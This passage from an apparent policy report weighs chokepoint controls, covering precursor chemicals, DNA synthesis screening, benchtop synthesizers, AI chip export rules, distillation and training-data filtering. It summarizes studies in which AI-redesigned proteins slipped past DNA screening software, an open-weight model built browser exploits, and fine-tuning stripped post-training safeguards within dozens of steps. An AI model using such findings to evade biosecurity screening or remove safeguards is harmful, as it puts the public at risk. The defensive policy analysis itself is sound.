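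Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, presented a different problem because export licences do not apply to purchases inside a country. The sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing at least 19 people. Smith (1995) observed in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Tool for Combating Chemical Terrorism* that chemical firms left to themselves were likely to pay less attention to small orders and to goods not meant for export.

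Japan also had no law against making chemical weapons. In a companion piece to Smith's, the physician Victor Sidel argued that this made it hard for the authorities to investigate suspected earlier use of the nerve agent. Japan passed such a law 16 days after the subway attack, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a page from its trade ministry (METI). The convention requires every member to have one.

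A shortage of chemicals does not seem to have been Aum's main obstacle. The sect was rich and had built a plant to make sarin by the ton, but an accident had shut it down, and most of the sect's scientists were inexperienced. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* reports that, according to experts, a trained chemist could make sarin from publicly available chemicals. If so, making chemicals scarce offers limited protection by itself against a small group, and much depends on noticing who is buying them.

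Export controls are therefore better suited to a state that needs hundreds of tons from abroad than to a group that buys smaller amounts at home. The two cases also show that the advice to concentrate on large producers has limits, because a small group with a nerve agent can kill many people, whereas a small methamphetamine laboratory accounts for little of the drug's total harm.

### Products that can be copied

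A bomb or a dose of a drug can be used only once, so producers need more of the input to make another. This helps every control in the table, because a control that misses one purchase still has a chance to stop the next.

Something that people can copy needs its original inputs only once. If a control stops each attempt with probability q, and there are k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

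P = 1 − q^k

Suppose a control stops 90 percent of attempts. If ten drug producers each try to make one batch, on average one batch reaches the market, so the control cuts supply by 90 percent. If ten groups try to make a product that anyone can then copy, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. With 30 groups, the chance is 96 percent. After the first success, the control on the original inputs does not limit the number of copies.

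Physical inputs can also have this problem. Iraq bought bacterial strains from foreign suppliers, and a laboratory can grow more bacteria from a single culture. Equipment does not multiply, but it lasts for years. UNMOVIC found that Iraq made biological agents largely with equipment its facilities had already bought for lawful purposes, and later limits on sales could not remove that equipment.

Ways around a control can spread, just as copies of a product can. Once some Mexican producers had learned to make strong methamphetamine from P2P, others could learn from them. This helps explain why markets recover and why repeating an old control may not work as well as it first did.

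A copied product may still need an input each time someone uses it. For example, an AI model needs computing power to run, and a digital DNA sequence needs a machine to turn it into DNA. Controlling that input can work even after the first copy has leaked, if the input is scarce or easy to monitor.

### What a delay is worth

Most of the drug controls that worked bought time. Suppose a control halves the harm from a drug on its first day, and the harm then returns evenly to its old level. The total harm averted is

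A = h·T / 2

where h is the initial reduction and T is the number of years until full recovery. With h at 0.5 and T at 1.5 years, A is 0.375, so the control averts as much harm as the drug would normally cause in four and a half months.

These figures resemble the course of hospital admissions in California after the 1995 supplier closure. The amount of harm averted depends heavily on how harm returns to its old level. If harm stayed at half that level for a year and then rose back steadily over six months, the control would avert 0.625 of a year's harm.

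The costs to lawful users may not fade at all. The next table shows how long a control can run before its total costs exceed its total benefits, if it halves harm at first and its effect then fades evenly.

| Time until harm fully recovers | Harm averted, in years of normal harm | Break-even time if the yearly cost is 2.5% of yearly harm | Break-even time if the yearly cost is 10% of yearly harm |
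|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.083 | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 18 months | 0.375 | 15 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 years | 1.25 | 50 years | 12.5 years |

In the 18-month case with the lower cost, the rule's remaining benefit falls below its running cost after about 17 months. Repealing it then would keep almost all of the benefit and avoid most of the cost. But repeal makes sense only if producers would not go back to the old input. If they would, the rule is still preventing some harm, even though total harm has returned to its old level.

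Displacement can also turn a temporary gain into a loss. If the replacement market is permanently 5 percent more harmful than the old one, the extra harm cancels the gain of 0.375 of a year's harm in seven and a half years. The calculation should also include side effects. Giommoni and colleagues list a study that links the American state pharmacy laws to increases of 3.7 percent in larceny and 3.2 percent in burglary.

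Delay is most clearly worthwhile when harm is continuous and the control is little burden to maintain. Closing a company that diverts chemicals fits this description well, because lawful customers can usually buy elsewhere and the enforcement operation does not have to continue for decades.

Postponing a single attack is different, because the same number of people may die later. The delay helps only if something can stop the attack in the meantime. If the police have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a plot, an 18-month delay gives them a 41 percent chance of discovering it during the delay.

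A government can also use the delay to prepare something more permanent. Iraq still lacked a dedicated supply of fermentation equipment when the Security Council imposed sanctions in 1990 and then sent inspectors. When anyone can copy a product, delay is useful mostly because it allows this preparation, since the first release can end the scarcity everywhere at once. An eighteen-month delay is then far more valuable if a vaccine, a software repair or some other defence will be ready by the end of it than if nobody is working on one.

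## DNA synthesis as a control point

Made-to-order DNA resembles a precursor because it can become part of the end product. Laboratories send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it for work on vaccines, diagnostic tests or gene therapies. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus could probably find its genome online but would still need the physical DNA. Most laboratories buy theirs from commercial suppliers, so governments have begun to ask these companies to check what they sell and to whom.

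Falling prices have made the question of controlling DNA synthesis more urgent. In 2002, scientists spent $300,000 synthesizing the poliovirus genome. The same genetic material now costs less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the American think tank IFP. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening projects, wrote the paper, so it is partly advocacy.

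AI may also make biological skills easier to acquire. Sentinel Bio co-funded a trial in which 153 people new to biology did laboratory work for eight weeks. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially help them complete the full set of tasks for making a virus. But the group with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and the models have improved since. If more people acquire the skills, obtaining the DNA becomes a more important obstacle.

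### How companies screen orders

Screening software compares each order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The synthesis company also checks that the customer is genuine. Staff review flagged orders and sometimes ask the customer for further assurances (*CRC-Screen*, 2026). The company can then fill, refuse or report the order.

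A DNA seller can learn more from an order than a fertilizer seller can, because the order includes the sequence. Ammonium nitrate is the same product whether a farmer or a bomber buys it. Screening software can clear most DNA orders because they match nothing dangerous, so the seller faces far fewer false alarms than a shop selling hair bleach would. But vaccine researchers also order pathogen sequences, so the seller still has to judge the customer.

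Reviewing customers used to be the expensive part of screening DNA orders, but AI can lower the cost. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so human review adds between 7 and 20 percent to the price, while the AI-assisted check adds less than 2 percent.

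### How DNA compares with chemical precursors

The table rates DNA synthesis on the features that helped or hindered controls on drugs and explosives.

| Feature | DNA synthesis | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | About 200 companies make gene-length DNA; up to five times as many make short strands | Mixed |
| Ease of replacement | Gene-length DNA is hard to make at home, but there are other routes to a pathogen | Fairly good for now |
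| Lawful use | Very large, but the sequence helps to identify harmless orders | Good |
| Countries taking part | None of the largest markets requires every supplier to screen | Poor, but may improve |
| Repeat need | A pathogen can copy itself | Poor |

Two hundred companies supply synthetic DNA, far fewer than the shops that sell peroxide but far more than the nine factories that once made the main ingredients of methamphetamine. About 33 percent of the companies are in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the EU. The main voluntary group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had 40 members from 10 countries in 2025 (Diggans 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*). Most large suppliers were screening orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently (Mehta and Hopkins 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

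Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 other possible control points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged none as promising as synthetic DNA. Restricting the usual medium for growing bacteria, for example, would achieve little because hobbyists already mix their own. But the researchers considered live pathogens a comparably important control point, since someone who has one does not need to build its genome. The effectiveness of DNA screening therefore also depends on the security of laboratories and pathogen collections.

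### The law in December 2026

| Place | Measure | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Adopted, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life science funding |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | Not passed | The Senate bill would extend screening to the private sector |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Under negotiation | Would cover all firms that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
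| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | In use, voluntary | Nobody |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled | Would cover private suppliers |
| China | No national rule | Some large companies screen voluntarily | Nobody |

US screening policy began with voluntary guidance in 2010. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to private companies that had developed screening software in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. From April 2025, grant recipients would have to buy from suppliers that screened sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. The minimum length would drop to 50 in October 2026.

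Nine days after the planned start of the first stage, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They issued the new policy 18 months after his order, on 5 November 2026. It applies to sequences of 50 nucleotides or more. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

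The largest change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will now set standards and test the screening services. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened. A grant recipient who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

These duties apply only where federal money is involved, so a supplier with only private customers can ignore them, and a private buyer can use any supplier. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A future president could also change the policy without Congress, and NIST has no guaranteed budget for its new work. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real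 progress but doubts that the money will arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science.

Legislation could close the gap for private buyers, but bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Support is unusually broad. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support suggests that they can bear the cost, but as with the chemical plant rules, established firms may also gain from a law that smaller rivals find harder to meet. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge this risk.

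The EU proposal is broader than the American policy because it would bind suppliers directly, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Health ministers held only a first debate on it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. National governments would enforce it, and they already enforce the EU's explosives rules with very uneven results.

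Some laws already apply to dangerous DNA. Countries that follow the Australia Group's control list restrict its export, but their domestic rules may not match. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives the example of Singapore, whose export law covers synthetic DNA while its law on domestic use lists only natural pathogens. France regulates synthetic DNA at home but has not told suppliers how to screen orders.

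Economic studies favour compulsory screening. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute RAND Europe that an EU-wide mandate would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for every euro spent. Voluntary measures would bring €193 million. A British study put the return at £3.50 per pound spent. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance of a man-made pandemic, which nobody can measure. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

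### What tests of screening have found

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the voluntary screening system by ordering potentially dangerous sequences, and most of the companies filled the orders. Specialists disputed the method. IFP says that several later or separate studies, kept private for security reasons, support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. Outsiders cannot check those studies, and the IFP paper's writers worked on one of them. IFP also reports that a supplier shipped a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome to the writers' shared office without asking questions.

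A test order for a DNA fragment shows whether a company's checks work, as "mystery shopping" by inspectors does for sellers of explosive precursors. A filled order does not show that the buyer could have caused an outbreak, because a fragment is not a virus. The new American policy provides for NIST to run such tests on both screening services and suppliers.

A second group of tests examined screening software rather than companies. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in Science that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the software missed some of them. Developers then updated the software, and detection improved. In laboratory tests, harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep working, so an altered sequence that escapes the software may be useless to an attacker.

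The newest results are better. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four updated screening programs on fragments of AI-redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still wants developers to find other ways of screening because AI design tools will continue to improve.

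Redesigned sequences pose the same problem as designer precursors, because a list of known sequences can always miss a new one. Some developers are therefore trying to predict what a sequence does rather than only checking whether it resembles a known one. This approach is similar to controlling a whole family of chemicals. Concern about redesign has also led to proposals to restrict the biological data used to train AI models.

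For now, IFP considers companies that don't screen DNA orders a bigger problem than the use of AI to evade screening. Better screening software has no effect at a company that doesn't use it.

### How much coverage would be enough

Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, with 90 percent of suppliers correctly identifying sequences of concern in realistic tests. Critics of partial screening say that one careless supplier undoes the work of all the others. Sentinel Bio disagrees, arguing that screening also discourages people from ordering such sequences and alerts the police to those who do.

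A simplified version of its model shows how much depends on that second effect. Suppose a malicious buyer chooses suppliers at random. If c is the share of suppliers that screen and e is the share of dangerous orders that their screening stops, the chance that any one order gets through is

g = 1 − c·e

If r is the chance that a blocked order ends the attempt, because the buyer gives up or the police step in, the chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is

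S = g / (g + (1 − g)·r)

The table gives S when screening stops 90 percent of dangerous orders.

| Suppliers that screen | 10% of blocked orders end the attempt | 50% do | 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

With 80 percent screening coverage, a buyer who keeps trying will usually succeed if companies only refuse orders. Prompt reports to the police, followed by investigations, can cut that chance by more than half. The model leaves out people deterred from ordering by fear of being caught, so it understates the benefit of reporting if there are many such people.

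Sentinel Bio expects this fear to matter a great deal. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had the transmitter, because thieves could not tell which ones did. But a car thief steals repeatedly and wants to stay out of prison, which is not true of some terrorists. Suicide bombers in Europe signed registers of chemical sales under their own names.

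The comparison also assumes that buyers cannot tell which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do, but CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that under the new American policy, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Grant recipients need to know where they may buy. A company missing from the list may still screen, but the list reduces the uncertainty that Sentinel Bio relies on. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this conflict.

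National laws alone may not achieve the 80 percent target soon. American and EU companies make up about 36 percent of gene-length suppliers, so even if they all screened, about 69 percent of the other suppliers would also have to screen to meet the target. China therefore matters most among the countries without a rule. Two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, already belong to the voluntary consortium.

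American purchasing power could extend the rules abroad. Buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 percent of world purchases of synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. A German supplier has already adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But the share of orders covered probably overstates the protection, since a malicious buyer would look for a supplier that doesn't follow the requirements.

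### Benchtop synthesizers

Benchtop synthesizers make DNA inside the buyer's laboratory. Production is most likely to disperse through these machines, because each one makes DNA that a laboratory would otherwise order from a company. Few laboratories have them today, but according to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, they may become much more capable and easier to obtain.

Screening can continue after DNA synthesizers have spread, because the machines themselves can enforce it. The new American policy requires a benchtop synthesizer to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, though it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. IFP argues that modern cryptography makes secure, centralized screening possible. Because owners physically control their machines, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls for tamper-resistant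 screening inside the device, along with regular updates and audits.

If this works, the manufacturers become the new control point. They can build screening into every machine before sale, which is far easier now than altering thousands of machines later. Synthesizers also use up chemicals, so manufacturers might be able to refuse supplies to owners who disable the screening.

Machines already in laboratories are harder to control than new ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the American policy covers only new machines. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but does not require them to. Controls on equipment for Iraq's weapons programme had the same weakness. Peresson and Stadler suggest that the EU give owners extra time to adapt old machines and exempt some that are near the end of their lives, with closer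 supervision by the institutions that own them.

### When one success may be enough

Unlike a drug, a pathogen that spreads between people makes its own copies, so DNA screening cannot limit an outbreak once someone has released the pathogen.

This makes small failures in screening more serious, but how serious depends on how many buyers could use the DNA. In the table's case where 80 percent of suppliers screen and half of blocked orders end the attempt, at least one of ten people trying independently is almost certain to get the DNA. If only one in a hundred people who get it can turn it into a working pathogen, the chance that any of the ten succeeds is about 4 percent, compared with about 10 percent if nobody screened. Imperfect screening still removes more than half of the risk because the remaining steps are hard. As AI or better equipment makes those steps easier, the same screening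 will remove a smaller share.

Sentinel Bio presents screening as a way to gain time for vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment. The time needed could be long. Even in the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

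## Computing power and training data as control points for AI

A developer may run thousands of specialized chips for months to train an AI model, but the result is a file that is easy to copy. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, no government can recall the copies people have downloaded. Limits on computing power, or compute, therefore affect some uses of AI much more than others.

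### Training, modifying and running a model

A company that wants to train a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) needs more compute than almost anyone else, so chip controls affect it directly.

Limits on computing power do little to stop someone from modifying an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning, a short period of further training on new examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. A limit strict enough to prevent fine-tuning would also block much ordinary business computing.

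Running a model uses compute, so controls on compute can still matter after the weights have spread, but only if the harmful use is large. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. No chip rule will stop a $1,000 attack, but one might hinder someone who wanted to attack a thousand programs at once, which would cost about $1 million at that rate.

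Those costs are falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. If the cost of attacks on software fell at the same rate, the $1,000 attack would cost about $77 after one year.

Counting chips also understates what they can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

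### The case for compute as a chokepoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI. Large-scale training is detectable, because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip. It is quantifiable, so officials can write a rule in numbers and check whether a company follows it. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits.

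Training a frontier model also requires chips in bulk, and a hundred smuggled chips are not enough. Drug producers, by contrast, need only a tiny share of the lawful supply of precursor chemicals.

Governments can use computing power as a control point in two ways. They can limit who gets chips, as the United States does with its export controls, or they can use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models to scrutinize. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter that regulators should combine with other tools, such as tests of what a model can do.

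### Why thresholds go out of date

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One cause of the change is better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

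C(t) = C(0) / g^t

where C(0) is the amount needed at the start. A threshold set at C(0) and left alone is then g^t times too high for that capability.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. If it falls threefold a year, a compute threshold will be 27 times too high after three years. A capability that once took 10^26 operations would then take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

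| Yearly fall in compute needed | How far too high the threshold is after 3 years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 times | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 125 times | 1.4 years |

It is uncertain which row is correct. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper from an AI governance research institute, models whether AI could speed up its own development. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. A government therefore can't set a schedule in advance for lowering its threshold and expect it to stay accurate. Roodman's 13-fold figure doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because it concerns the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

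A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as developers spend more, covering many models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Raising the threshold would spare regulators much of the work of overseeing these models but exempt more of the dangerous ones. Lowering it to keep up with better algorithms would cover still more developers.

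Thresholds on training compute also leave out the compute used to run a model after training. A model can often do better if it works on each question for longer, so one trained below a threshold may perform like one trained above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach. A rule that counted the extra compute would depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it. But the paper acknowledges that gains from longer thinking can level off. An old model given 100,000 times as much compute per question might not make good use of most of it.

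All of this weakens thresholds more than it weakens control of the chips themselves. An outdated threshold fails to flag a dangerous model, but a company without enough chips still cannot train one until more efficient methods reduce the number it needs to the number it can get.

### Leaders also gain from efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two results of falling costs. More developers can afford a given capability, which they call the access effect. Each developer can also get a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. In simplified form, what a developer can achieve depends on

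E = I × H × A

where I is the money invested, H is how much computation a dollar buys, and A is how much the algorithms get out of each computation.

Suppose one developer has $1 million, another has $1 billion, and the cost of training a given model falls 27-fold. The smaller developer can now train a model that would once have cost $27 million, but the larger one can train a model that would have cost $27 billion, so its lead is still a thousandfold. New capabilities would usually appear first at the richest companies, which gives a government time to study them before they spread.

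A lead in capability is reassuring if the stronger models can protect against the weaker ones, for example by finding and repairing software flaws first. It is less reassuring if a capability is dangerous at a fixed level, because a model good enough to help someone make a virus is still dangerous when a better model exists. Pilz and colleagues accept this and conclude that governments must prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

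Large developers may gain more from algorithmic improvements than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If this pattern is common, efficiency figures from frontier models exaggerate how quickly small developers can catch up, and a threshold would go out of date more slowly than the table implies.

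### American chip controls in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has not tightened the rules steadily.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing and controls on some model weights |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
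| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of some chip sales to China |
| May 2026 | BIS states that licence duties also cover foreign units of Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, requires licences for five more countries and rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) opened a way to sell China chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The policy works like a quota, limiting each seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what that seller ships to customers in the United States. China could therefore receive up to a third of the two countries' combined supply of that chip.

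BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop remote computing from defeating the limits on physical shipments. A company in China can use chips in Malaysia over the internet. This form of displacement has no close equivalent among chemicals, because a trafficker needs the acid or solvent in the laboratory.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires sellers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

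The rule counts compute as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, they would need more than a year to train a model with 10^25 operations and over ten years for 10^26. Fine-tuning that used 10^23 operations would take about four days. The rule is therefore aimed at people who train large models and barely restricts those who modify them.

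Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, though most American companies operating there are exempt. The Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS dropped its export classification for model weights in the same rule, so the controls now apply mainly to hardware.

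BIS can act quickly. It filed the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, while the UN procedure for one fentanyl precursor took 16 months. Its rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. But the reversals since January 2025 show that a new administration may remove controls its predecessor added.

### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Some chips reach China illegally. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, since smugglers have a reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials but less reason to hide them from Chinese officials. Differences in how the two countries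 classify goods could account for part of the gap.

Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers that the shipper had declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The shipment's value is about 0.4 percent of the gap Juniewicz found. A single seizure gives little idea of how much gets through, as with fertilizer on the Afghan border.

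CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company that American policymakers are examining, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has published a figure for how many chips, if any, were diverted.

The controls seem to have left China with much less compute than the United States, despite smuggling. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Some of this gap may be due to spending, since American companies spend more on data centres and would probably hold the largest share even without the controls.

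China's own chips are the obvious substitute for imported ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, so Chinese producers cannot easily replace all their former imports. But a rule that keeps out the best foreign chips also gives domestic chipmakers customers they might otherwise lack. Advanced chips are far harder to make than P2P methamphetamine, so Chinese chipmakers should need longer than the roughly two years Mexican drug producers took to recover, though the delay may not be permanent.

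### Distillation as a replacement

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another company's stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this can produce comparable capabilities with substantially less compute, perhaps below any regulatory threshold.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that fine-tuning several smaller existing models on only about 800,000 examples produced with its stronger R1 model made them much better at reasoning. DeepSeek owned R1, so it was not evading anyone's controls, but the technique works with any model whose answers a developer can collect.

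Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. If the model is available only through its developer's service, the developer can look for customers who collect answers on an unusual scale, much as a chemical supplier looks for odd orders. Like the supplier, the developer faces a base-rate problem, because many businesses have lawful reasons to send millions of questions. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor for distillation this way, because users can run the model on their own computers.

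### What the lag of open models shows

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail by finding the date on which a closed model first reached the same score.

| What they measured | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days | Raschka |
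| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 | Open models in general | 4.4 months | Mozilla |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart caution in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that some of the scores used for that figure are based on only a few tests. The last figure comes from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software.

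These lags limit how long keeping a model's weights private can delay the spread of its abilities. If a closed model could do something dangerous in September 2026, an open one could probably do something similar by the end of the year, or by spring if the danger was in hacking. The leading companies may have had private models at that level earlier, so the true lag behind them may be longer. Defenders with early access to those models would then have more time to repair weaknesses than the public dates imply.

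It is much harder to tell what the chip controls contributed. Raschka's series begins in May 2024, when the controls were already 19 months old, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after they began. Measured on the day of release, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It neither grew steadily, as one might expect if the controls were having a stronger effect each year, nor shrank steadily.

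Amazon's open model is the best reason for caution about attributing the lag to chips. Amazon can buy chips that Chinese companies cannot, yet its model is about three months further behind than the best Chinese open model. Much of the lag must therefore come from something other than chips, such as how much a company invests in models it gives away. An American developer with a better model may also choose not to publish it.

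A short lag between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that the controls have failed, because without them Chinese companies might have been level with the leaders or ahead. Distillation could also keep the lag short while the controls limit everything else, since a company that learns from a rival's model can stay close behind it even with few chips. The lag also measures only the best model each side can make. China could match American models within three months and still lack the chips to run its own for as many users or agents.

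Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are catching up faster. The length of task that open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Such extrapolations have a poor record when a single new model can change the slope, and Raschka's measure does not show the same trend.

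### Filtering training data

Data is the AI input least like a chemical precursor. Training a model on a text does not use the text up, and everyone who copied it still has it. Sastry and colleagues consider data much harder than compute to keep from people. Afghanistan offered to compensate farmers for handing in fertilizer, but no government could take a scientific paper out of circulation that way.

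A developer can still leave dangerous material out of its own training data, much as a manufacturer can reformulate a fertilizer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of such filtering would survive tampering after release. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out text related to biological threats for some of them, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

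Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. Existing safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the safeguards they were compared with, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

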